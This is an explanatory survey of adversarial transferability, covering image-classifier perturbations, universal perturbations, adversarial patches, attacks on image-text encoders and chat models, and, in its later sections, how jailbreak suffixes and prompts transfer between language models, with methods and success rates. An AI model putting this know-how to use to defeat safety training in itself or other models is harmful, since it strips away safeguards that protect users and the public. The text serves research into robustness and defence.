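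Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit a quirk of one network and how often they change something that networks share. They built standard attacks on one network and tested them on four others with the same design. When the attacks could change each number by up to 3 steps out of 255, about 40 percent of the successful ones shifted the other networks' answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8 steps, only 0.2 percent had so little effect. Small attacks therefore often exploit a quirk of one network, while larger ones nearly always change something shared. This is probably another reason Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations rarely transferred.

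Crawford and colleagues also found that quirks are easy to disturb. When they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and changed the colours of the attacked pictures, standard attacks still produced the chosen label 95 percent of the time. Attacks built not to transfer usually stopped working, and the network again gave the correct label for 86 percent of the pictures. This is consistent with the success of attacks that average gradients over many altered copies of a picture.

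### Features packed into overlapping directions

The relabelling experiment shows that networks share useful features, but not why those features are so easy to disturb. One explanation is that the weakness arises when a network compresses what it has learned. At each layer, a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If the list has n numbers, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. A network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition* and works well as long as few of the features occur in the same picture.

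The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is usually small because most features are absent. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. Raising each of those 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading of feature j, as much as if feature j were fully present.

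Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became easier to fool as they packed in more features, apart from a dip in vulnerability at one arrangement. Training them to resist attacks reduced this packing, which is called superposition. The researchers could not control superposition in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and had to estimate it indirectly, so they could not test whether it causes the weakness there.

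Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, after compressing the evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than classes. For these networks, the best attack for changing the answer from class j to class k alters the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). If a second network's directions vᵢ are a rotated copy of the first network's, all these products are the same, so the best attack is too, even though the numbers inside the two networks look different.

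Whether two networks arrange features the same way depends on which features occur together in the data. A network tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, which limits the possible arrangements. When all the features were independent, attacks on one network succeeded on another only 5 percent of the time. The rate was 33 percent when features occurred in linked pairs and 98 percent when the links connected all the classes in a ring.

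The superposition account differs most from that of Ilyas and colleagues in holding that attacks transfer only if networks arrange their shared features in the same way. The networks with independent features learned the same task from the same kind of data and used the same evidence, yet attacks hardly transferred between them. Ilyas and colleagues also hold that a feature's fragility depends on the data and the size of the perturbation, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another. A network with enough room to keep its features apart should be harder to fool. In the artificial task, all 1,000 attacks on networks with as many numbers as classes failed.

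The evidence from real pictures is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer before the output had only two numbers, but 0.16 when it had ten, as many as there were classes. Ordinary classifiers usually have far more than ten numbers in that layer and are still easy to fool, so overlap between class directions can't be the whole explanation, though features in earlier layers may also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause.

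### Adversarial training and its cost

If networks depend on fragile patterns, one defence is to make those patterns useless during training. In *adversarial training*, the developer computes a perturbation against the current version of the network for each training picture, and then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. Repeating this throughout training minimises the average of

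max L(x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ within the size limit,

where L is the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y).

The defence works, but it makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 70.9 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.3 to 90.8 percent. The accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' network rose from 0.7 to 61.6 percent under a different attack and fell from 94.1 to 87.8 percent on ordinary pictures. Errors on ordinary pictures roughly doubled in both cases.

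Making a network more robust can make it less accurate. If non-robust features help to predict the label, a network that stops using them loses information. On the superposition account, a network that keeps its features further apart has room for fewer of them. This trade-off isn't inevitable for every task, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

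### Slightly robust source models

Adversarial training also changes how well attacks built on a network transfer to other models. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50 trained with different amounts of adversarial training. The table shows how often their most successful type of attack made other models give the chosen label, with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. The numbers in the headings are the overall length of the perturbations used in training. At 0.1, the perturbations averaged less than a tenth of one step, so the training was very mild.

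| Target model | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source (0.1) | More robust source (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

VGG-16 gains the most percentage points, but the relative gains are largest for the two transformers, ViT and CLIP, on which attacks from the ordinary source almost always failed. CLIP learned by matching pictures with written descriptions rather than from ImageNet labels. Better attack methods, such as L2T in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, have since reduced the need for a robust source.

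Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may share only a few fragile ones. Their earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), proposes that small fragile patterns are usually entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. An attack on a slightly robust network would have to change the larger patterns, which would also disturb many of the small ones. With much stronger adversarial training, the source network stops using many of the fragile patterns that ordinary targets depend on, so attacks built on it do not disturb those patterns and succeed less often.

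Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain the same rise and fall using gradients in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* Adversarial training makes the source's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the source's gradients less similar to the target's, which hurts transfer. The first effect is larger when the training is mild, but the second overtakes it as the training gets stronger. They attribute the loss of similarity to the source's training data, since its perturbed pictures differ systematically from the ordinary ones the target learned from. To check this, they changed the source's data in other ways, such as blending pictures together or cutting pieces out of them. Every method they tried made the gradients less similar and the attacks less transferable, even when it made the source more accurate.

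The best source network for an attack also depends on how the target was trained. Springer and colleagues attacked networks with strong adversarial training. Attacks built on an ordinary network failed, and the success rate rose steadily as the source network became more robust.

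## Single perturbations that work on many images and many models

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation before seeing the images it will be added to. The perturbation has to exploit something common to how one network responds to many images, which may not be true of other networks.

### Building the perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, about ten for each label:

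1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next photograph x. If adding v already changes the network's label for x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across the boundary into another label, and add that change to v.
4. If v is now too large, shrink it back to the size limit. Under a limit of 10 steps out of 255, a value of 12 becomes 10.
5. After the last photograph, start again with the first, and stop once v changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

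One pass is usually not enough, because a change that flips one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one.

With a limit of 10 steps, the perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8 percent (VGG-19) and 93.7 percent (VGG-F) of 50,000 photographs not used to build them. These rates were within two points of those on the 10,000 photographs that were used, so the perturbations were not just fitted to those photographs. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per label, changed the labels of more than 30 percent of new ones.

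On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, a universal perturbation changed 85 percent of labels, while random noise of the same size changed 10 percent. Both had an overall length of 2,000, or about 5 steps per color value in the picture.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each network's perturbation on five others. As before, the percentages are shares of all photographs, not transfer rates.

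| Source network | Source itself | Most affected other network | Least affected other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | CaffeNet, 71.8% | VGG-16 and VGG-19, 42.1% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | VGG-F, 74.0% | VGG-16 and VGG-19, 39.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | VGG-F, 46.2% | VGG-16, 39.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | VGG-19, 73.1% | CaffeNet, 55.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | VGG-16, 73.5% | GoogLeNet, 53.6% |
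| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | GoogLeNet, 50.5% | VGG-19, 45.5% |

Perturbations transferred best from CaffeNet to VGG-F and worst from GoogLeNet to VGG-16. Transfer rates exceeded 70 percent only between closely related networks. A perturbation that works on more images does not necessarily work on more networks. Of all the perturbations, VGG-19's changed the smallest share of labels on the network it was made for, but it changed more than half the labels on every other network, which VGG-F's and CaffeNet's did not.

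### Shared directions out of the correct class

For any one photograph, the shortest perturbation that leaves the correct label's region is perpendicular to the region's boundary. In an image with d numbers, the angle between a random direction and that perpendicular has a cosine of about 1/√d, so a random perturbation must be about √d times as long to cross the boundary. For an image with about 150,000 numbers, √d is nearly 400. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length of a random perturbation at about 20,000 for most photographs, which implies that the shortest perturbation has a length of only about 50.

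The shortest ways out of different photographs must be related. If they weren't, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one, but a length of 2,000 is enough. To check this, the researchers computed the shortest way out for many photographs and looked for a small set of directions that would account for most of them. A few directions mattered much more than the rest, which does not happen with random vectors.

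A random perturbation of length 2,000, made by mixing only the 100 most important directions, changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of new photographs, compared with 10 percent for ordinary noise. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A random vector in a 100-dimensional space has a cosine of about 0.1 with any given direction in it, so it moves a photograph about 200 along the shortest path to the boundary, where 50 would be enough to cross. But half the time it moves the photograph away from the boundary, which would keep the rate below 50 percent if the boundary were flat. The step-by-step procedure does better because it searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

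Many different universal perturbations can fool the same model. When the researchers shuffled the photographs and computed new perturbations, these pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two. This variety also makes the weakness hard to remove. After extra training on pictures containing ten universal perturbations, VGG-F was still vulnerable to a newly computed one, which changed 76.2 percent of labels, down from 93.7 percent before the training. Further rounds of the same training did not help.

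The boundary's shape matters as well as its orientation. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves towards many of the pictures along shared directions. A step in such a direction reaches the boundary sooner than if the boundary were flat. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the boundaries of many modern networks are, strictly speaking, made of flat pieces, so the argument has to be about their shape on a larger scale.

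### A pattern that overrides the picture

The geometry does not explain what these shared directions contain. GoogLeNet's universal perturbation made the network assign most photographs one of a handful of labels, which suggests that it may have been recognising something in the perturbation itself.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested this idea on VGG-19. They gave the network a photograph, a perturbation, and the two added together, and compared the scores it gave to all 1,000 labels. With a universal perturbation built to produce the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. With a perturbation tailored to the photograph, the scores for the sum were closer to those for the photograph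 than to those for the perturbation, even though the label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation is itself a strong feature, and that the photograph acts as background noise.

If so, it should hardly matter which photographs the attacker uses to build it. Zhang and colleagues built targeted universal perturbations with pictures from collections other than ImageNet, and these worked almost as well. Perturbations built for VGG-16 with a collection of scenes produced the chosen label on 73 percent of ImageNet test photographs, averaged over eight labels. Plain white images and random noise worked less well in place of photographs, so the photographs still matter somewhat.

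We might expect a strong feature to transfer well, especially one that people can partly recognise. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that magnified universal perturbations for "bird" contain bird-like shapes. Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations tailored to a single image stop working after a shift of more than eight pixels.

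But the universal perturbations transferred less well than tailored ones of the same size, both to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16. They also did worse in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. With ten classes to choose from, a network that learned only from tailored perturbations classified 74.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.2 percent for one that learned from universal perturbations. Accuracy fell as each perturbation was shared by more pictures, to 34.3 percent for 16 pictures and 19.1 percent for 256. This is likely because a tailored perturbation can change many faint patterns that networks share, while a universal one has to rely on the few patterns strong enough to outweigh the content of any picture in the source network.

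This would also explain why a perturbation that fools a second network rarely produces the chosen label there. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the "sea lion" perturbation built on one network made another give a wrong label on 35 to 83 percent of photographs. But the wrong label was "sea lion" less than 2 percent of the time, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, where it was 14 percent in one direction and 45 percent in the other.

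### Adversarial patches

An *adversarial patch* is a visible universal attack that completely replaces one small area of an image, for example with a printed sticker, instead of changing every pixel slightly. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a single patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work wherever it ended up. The image classifier VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97 percent confidence. When the researchers put their sticker beside the banana, VGG-16 classified the image as a toaster with 99 percent confidence.

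"Adversarial Patch" offers an explanation similar to the strong-feature view. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than a real object. A picture of a real toaster of the same size was much less effective at producing the label "toaster".

Patches built on four networks also worked on a fifth, but a printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) measured transfer more widely in *ImageNet-Patch*, using ten patches built on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. Each patch covered about a twentieth of the picture and targeted one label.

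| Networks | Patch produces the chosen label | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three source networks | 26–61% | 56–70% | 9–29% |
| Three unseen ordinary networks | 2–11% | 70–74% | 41–54% |
| Three unseen adversarially trained networks | under 1% | 54–64% | 39–50% |

As with the "sea lion" perturbation, the patch still caused errors in other models but rarely made them choose the intended label. Some of those errors probably occur because the patch hides part of the picture, as any patch would.

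*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that someone who puts a patch by the road may not know which model a passing car uses, so transfer between models matters. Patches can also depend too much on the scene in which the attacker builds them. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), an earlier method for attacking robot-control models produced patches that looked like the robot's own gripper, which made them less effective on other models and in other settings. The paper's own patch disturbs the model's internal features instead, and it transferred to unseen models and from simulation to physical robots.

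### Image-text encoders

Much recent work attacks CLIP and similar encoders. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers that are close together if the sentence describes the picture. It can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "an image of a dog". Many chat models that accept images also use a CLIP encoder to process them, so one perturbation that disturbs these encoders could affect many systems.

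In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used a pool of up to 64 encoders to build a single perturbation that works on many images and models. It changes each pixel value by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255, and pushes the list of numbers an encoder produces for each picture away from its original value. Each step of the method uses only part of the pool, mainly the encoders that the current perturbation fools least.

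They tested it on nine encoders outside the pool and on chat models that captioned pictures or answered questions about them. The table shows the share of original performance lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 20 percent counts as a 75 percent loss.

| Encoders in the pool | Classification, nine unseen encoders | BLIP2, captions | BLIP2, questions | MiniGPT-4, captions | MiniGPT-4, questions |
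|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 18.9% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 44.8% | 58.5% | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 52.9% | 68.8% | 24.6% | 6.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% | 28.6% | 4.0% |

The classification column averages results on eight image datasets, which range from 57 percent on one set of everyday objects and animals to 98 percent on CIFAR-100. Most of the gain seems to come from using varied sources rather than from choosing them cleverly, since choosing at random among 16 encoders at each step still gave 66.9 percent.

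BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same image encoder, but the attack cut BLIP2's performance on the questions by two thirds and barely reduced MiniGPT-4's. Knowing that an attack fools an encoder is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect a model built on that encoder. Some of the difference may arise because Huang and colleagues had to stretch the perturbation by different amounts to fit the larger images that each model takes.

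Using many source encoders also made targeted universal attacks transfer. Huang and colleagues chose a sentence, added it to the list of possible captions, and built a perturbation to make encoders match pictures to it over the other captions. With 64 source encoders, the perturbation worked on unseen encoders for 80 percent of pictures on average. Chat models' captions followed the chosen sentence more loosely. When it was about a great white shark flying over a bridge, BLIP2 described "a shark flying over a city". The models' captions averaged only 11 to 18 on a standard measure of matching wording, where an identical caption would score 100.

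The untargeted perturbations look to people like buildings mixed with nonsense writing. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on aerial and satellite images, the pattern looked like aerial and satellite images instead, even if they built it with ordinary photographs. So the pattern seems to come from what the encoders learned, as the strong-feature view would suggest. But one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders does not treat the building-like pattern as a building. With the pattern added, it most often labelled pictures of scenes "cheese factory" and pictures of food "cheese plate".

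Transfer was poor from convolutional encoders to vision transformers but worked in the other direction. It also mostly failed on two adversarially trained encoders, which lost only 13.4 and 6.6 percent of their accuracy, even though their training had covered changes of no more than 2 steps. Both still lost about 96 percent of their accuracy when a patch was used. Only a penalty during optimisation limited the patch's size, and this test used the lightest penalty, so the patch may have covered much of the picture.

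*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends targeted universal attacks to commercial models whose internals are secret. On pictures not used to build the perturbation, the attack succeeded 61.7 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 56.7 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0, compared with 38.0 and 36.8 percent for a plain universal perturbation. On the pictures used to build it, the attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time against GPT-4o, so the perturbation was partly fitted to those pictures. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that universal patches transferred less well to new collections of pictures than to other models, probably because the collections contain different kinds of images.

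*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which combines a universal image perturbation with a fixed word inserted into every text, reports limited transfer in some settings, particularly when perturbations must be small. Universal perturbations may be unable to produce some effects. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks meant to make a model's confidence harder to measure. Tailored perturbations lowered the score of one confidence measure by 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the effect of a universal perturbation stayed within 0.024 of that of equally large random noise.

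## When jailbreaks transfer between language models

A jailbreak developed on a freely downloadable language model sometimes works on a commercial one whose internals are secret. Reported success rates range from zero to almost 100 percent, depending on the attack, the two models, and how researchers decide whether an answer is harmful.

### Early results

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. They ran the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and then tried the text on commercial models with 388 new requests.

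| Target model | Request alone | One added text | Any of four added texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These percentages are out of all 388 requests, so they are not transfer rates. In the last column, the attacker gets four tries, and an attack on PaLM-2 counts as a success if any of eight answers complied. Newer models have since replaced all five.

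Later studies examined two of Zou and colleagues' findings further. The attacks transferred best to GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Transfer also improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, which suggests that the text had begun to overfit the source models.

A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same kind of search on 13 open models and found that transfer was unreliable. On average, adding text built on Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the share of harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. All three had gone through *preference training*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Text built on Llama 2 7B did not work reliably on the larger Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

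But Llama 2 13B was hard to jailbreak even with direct attacks. Text built using the model itself raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. When a direct attack on a model fails, we can learn little from a failed transferred attack about whether that model shares weaknesses with another.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on Llama 2's answers. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of plain harmful requests, almost as few as Llama 2, but it was less robust to attack. A direct attack broke it within a few search steps.

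### Measuring strength and similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025, also listed as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He argue that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent text. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the largest about 140 times the size of the smallest. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in total.

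Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). If the scores of the ten answers are s₁ to s₁₀, then

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Angell and colleagues measured a prompt's strength on the source model and its success on the target model. Strength is the average score of the model's answers, and success is the highest score. A prompt that gets nine answers scored 0 and one scored 0.9 therefore has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The highest score matters because an attacker who can try a prompt ten times needs only one harmful answer. They counted the target as broken if success was 0.5 or more.

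To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's representation of each prompt, at a layer four fifths of the way through the model. For every prompt, they found the k other prompts with the closest representations, with k = 100. Each model therefore has a set of links from prompts to their nearest neighbours. If the two models' sets are G₁ and G₂, then

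similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

which is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Only the neighbours matter, so the measure works even if one model's representations are longer lists of numbers than the other's.

Take four prompts and k = 1:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
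| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Shopping list | Packing list | Bread recipe |
| Packing list | Shopping list | Shopping list |

The models have three of their five distinct links in common, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes the more usual form of the measure, which averages the share of neighbours that the models have in common and would give 3/4 = 0.75 here. A similarity of J on Angell and colleagues' scale equals 2J/(1 + J) on the other one, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

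### Similar models break on the same prompts

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would break the target. Their score is the chance that a random prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For every two models, they averaged the scores from both directions.

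Pairs of very similar models never had low scores, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Some jailbreaks may work on almost any model, regardless of how it represents text. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the score rose fairly steadily with similarity.

The score measures whether prompts rank in the same order on both models, not how often attacks transfer. If 1,000 prompts were strong on the source and only the ten strongest broke the target, the score would be perfect even though 99 percent of the strong prompts had failed. The result is therefore compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding that some models resist nearly everything. The prompts also came from an existing collection, so this part of the study tested whether two models share weaknesses, rather than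 whether an attack built on one works on the other.

### Making one model more like another

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed how similar the models were. They trained a source model on the target's answers to harmless requests, along with some of the source's own refusals so that it would not lose its ability to refuse. They never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

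This training, a form of *distillation*, raised similarity in all three pairs tested. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. On the other scale, that is equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours among each prompt's 100 nearest to about 59. Unrelated models would share about one. Prompts that were strong on the source also became more successful on the target, both in the existing collection and among new attacks built on the trained source.

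The experiment is good evidence that training on harmless answers is enough to make a model a better source of attacks, and it supports Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that similarity caused this improvement. The training probably also changed how the source model words its answers, and it could change which prompts count as strong on that model. Similarity and transfer did not rise together during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They conclude that developers should add safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its answers, rather than rely on refusal training alone.

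### Whether models are converging

Angell and colleagues connect their result to the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models converge on the same statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if their designs and training data differ. If the hypothesis is right, jailbreaks that exploit shared representations might transfer more easily between future models.

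Research in 2026 supports only a narrower version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making models deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in both scale and what they compare.

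Angell and colleagues measured the kind of agreement that survived, but they did not correct their scores for size. The scores also depend on k, the number of neighbours compared, and any two models would score 1 if k covered every other prompt. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that an overlap of about 1 percent, even if it is far above chance, shows partial agreement rather than convergence. Even if representations do converge, companies can still give their models different safety training.

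### Attacks that fit their source too closely

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why transfer fails. In this account, a jailbreak works by drawing the model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent, and the search for a jailbreak achieves this by exploiting details of the source model that other models lack.

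The researchers removed the words of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the request's intent. In one example, they added text built using Llama 2 7B. The added text accounted for 63 percent of the total effect on that model but only 35 percent on Llama 2 13B, which could still pick out the harmful words. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the added text, its share fell to 40 percent even on Llama 2 7B. The attack depended on an exact sequence of words, much as some image attacks depend on exact pixels.

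Lin and colleagues also compared two attacks built on Llama 2 7B. One adds unreadable text found with the kind of search Zou and colleagues used, and the other uses readable prompts written by a language model.

| Target model | Unreadable text | Readable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
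| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

The readable prompts transferred more evenly, as the overfitting explanation predicts. These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they are probably too high, but the difference between the columns is large.

The two explanations disagree about whether a jailbreak that is stronger on the source model transfers better. Angell and colleagues expect that it does. Lin and colleagues expect that, past some point, an attack gets stronger on the source by exploiting things the target does not share. In Zou and colleagues' search, transfer first rose and then fell, so the first explanation fits the rise and the second fits the fall. *JailBound* (2026) provides newer evidence for the second explanation, overfitting. Prompts from its most aggressive optimisation on a Qwen model transferred less well than those from a gentler search to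 all seven of the smaller Llama and Qwen models for which it lists both rates.

I think the explanations are compatible. The prompts in Angell and colleagues' main test did not come from a search on the source model, so they had little chance to overfit it. An attack that relies on a source's peculiarities should still work on a target that shares them. The hardest result for the similarity explanation is that attacks failed to transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B, which one would expect to be similar. But neither was among Angell and colleagues' 20 models, and the 13B model also resists direct attacks.

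### Pushing a model away from refusal

A third explanation looks at what the added text does inside the model. In many language models, a single direction in the space of representations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the average representation of harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and moving a representation along this *refusal direction* makes the model more likely to refuse. If v is that direction, a the representation of a request, and a′ its representation with the added text, then

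push = a·v − a′·v

is how far the text moves the request away from refusal.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes, or texts added to the end of a request, for each of four models. The more strongly a suffix pushed the model away from its internal refusal direction, the more likely it was to work on requests other than the one it was built for. This push was the best predictor of transfer in three of the models, but in Vicuna the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference to whether a suffix transferred between them.

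Most of this evidence concerns how universal an attack is within one model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two models, and attacks transferred far more often from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen to Llama. Push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded on Llama to test it there. The researchers describe Llama as the more strongly safety-trained model. As with image classifiers, the similarity between two models can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction, and Angell and colleagues' averaging would hide that difference.

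### Two training runs on the same data

If shared training data gives image classifiers the same weaknesses, two language models that learn from the same text should break on the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of the same design. They first trained three models on each of 25 collections of text. Each set of three differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

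Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The table shows how closely two models' non-refusal rates matched across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. The last column covers only the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, and gives the other model's non-refusal rate on them divided by the first model's.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative rate on the best prompts |
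|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| The same text, but different runs | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Changing the random seed of the original training mattered over five times as much as also changing the text. The text had more influence on how often a model broke, accounting for about half of that variation between models.

The last column matters more to an attacker. Even between models from different runs with different text, the best prompts lost only about 8 percent of their effect. But the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in only 27 percent of pairs with the same text and different runs, compared with 67 percent of pairs from the same run. A developer who tests one model and blocks the most effective template may therefore miss the most effective one for the next model.

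These models probably have more in common than commercial ones do, since they share a design and a set of safety examples. The collections of text may also contain some of the same patterns, so the small effect of changing the collections does not show that data is unimportant.

### How lenient judges inflate transfer rates

The simplest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to look for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success, even if it is vague, off the subject or useless. Lin and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97.7 percent of the time by this standard, but 63.6 percent of the time when GPT-4 also had to confirm that the answer was harmful.

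Suppose 40 of 100 prompts get harmful answers from the source model, and 10 of those also get harmful answers from the target model. The transfer rate is 25 percent. If many prompts lead both models to give compliant but empty answers, a lenient judge might count 80 successes on the source and 60 of those on the target, for a rate of 75 percent. The judge's mistakes inflate the rate because they occur on the same prompts for both models. Mistakes on the source alone would lower it.

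Angell and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments and switched to a stricter judge, which scores how useful a harmful answer is. The number of answers collected per prompt also matters. For nearly one in five prompts, the same model gave at least one answer with the lowest possible score and one with the highest. If a prompt works on a fifth of tries, a researcher who collects one answer will usually record a failure, but one who collects ten will see at least one success about 89 percent of the time.

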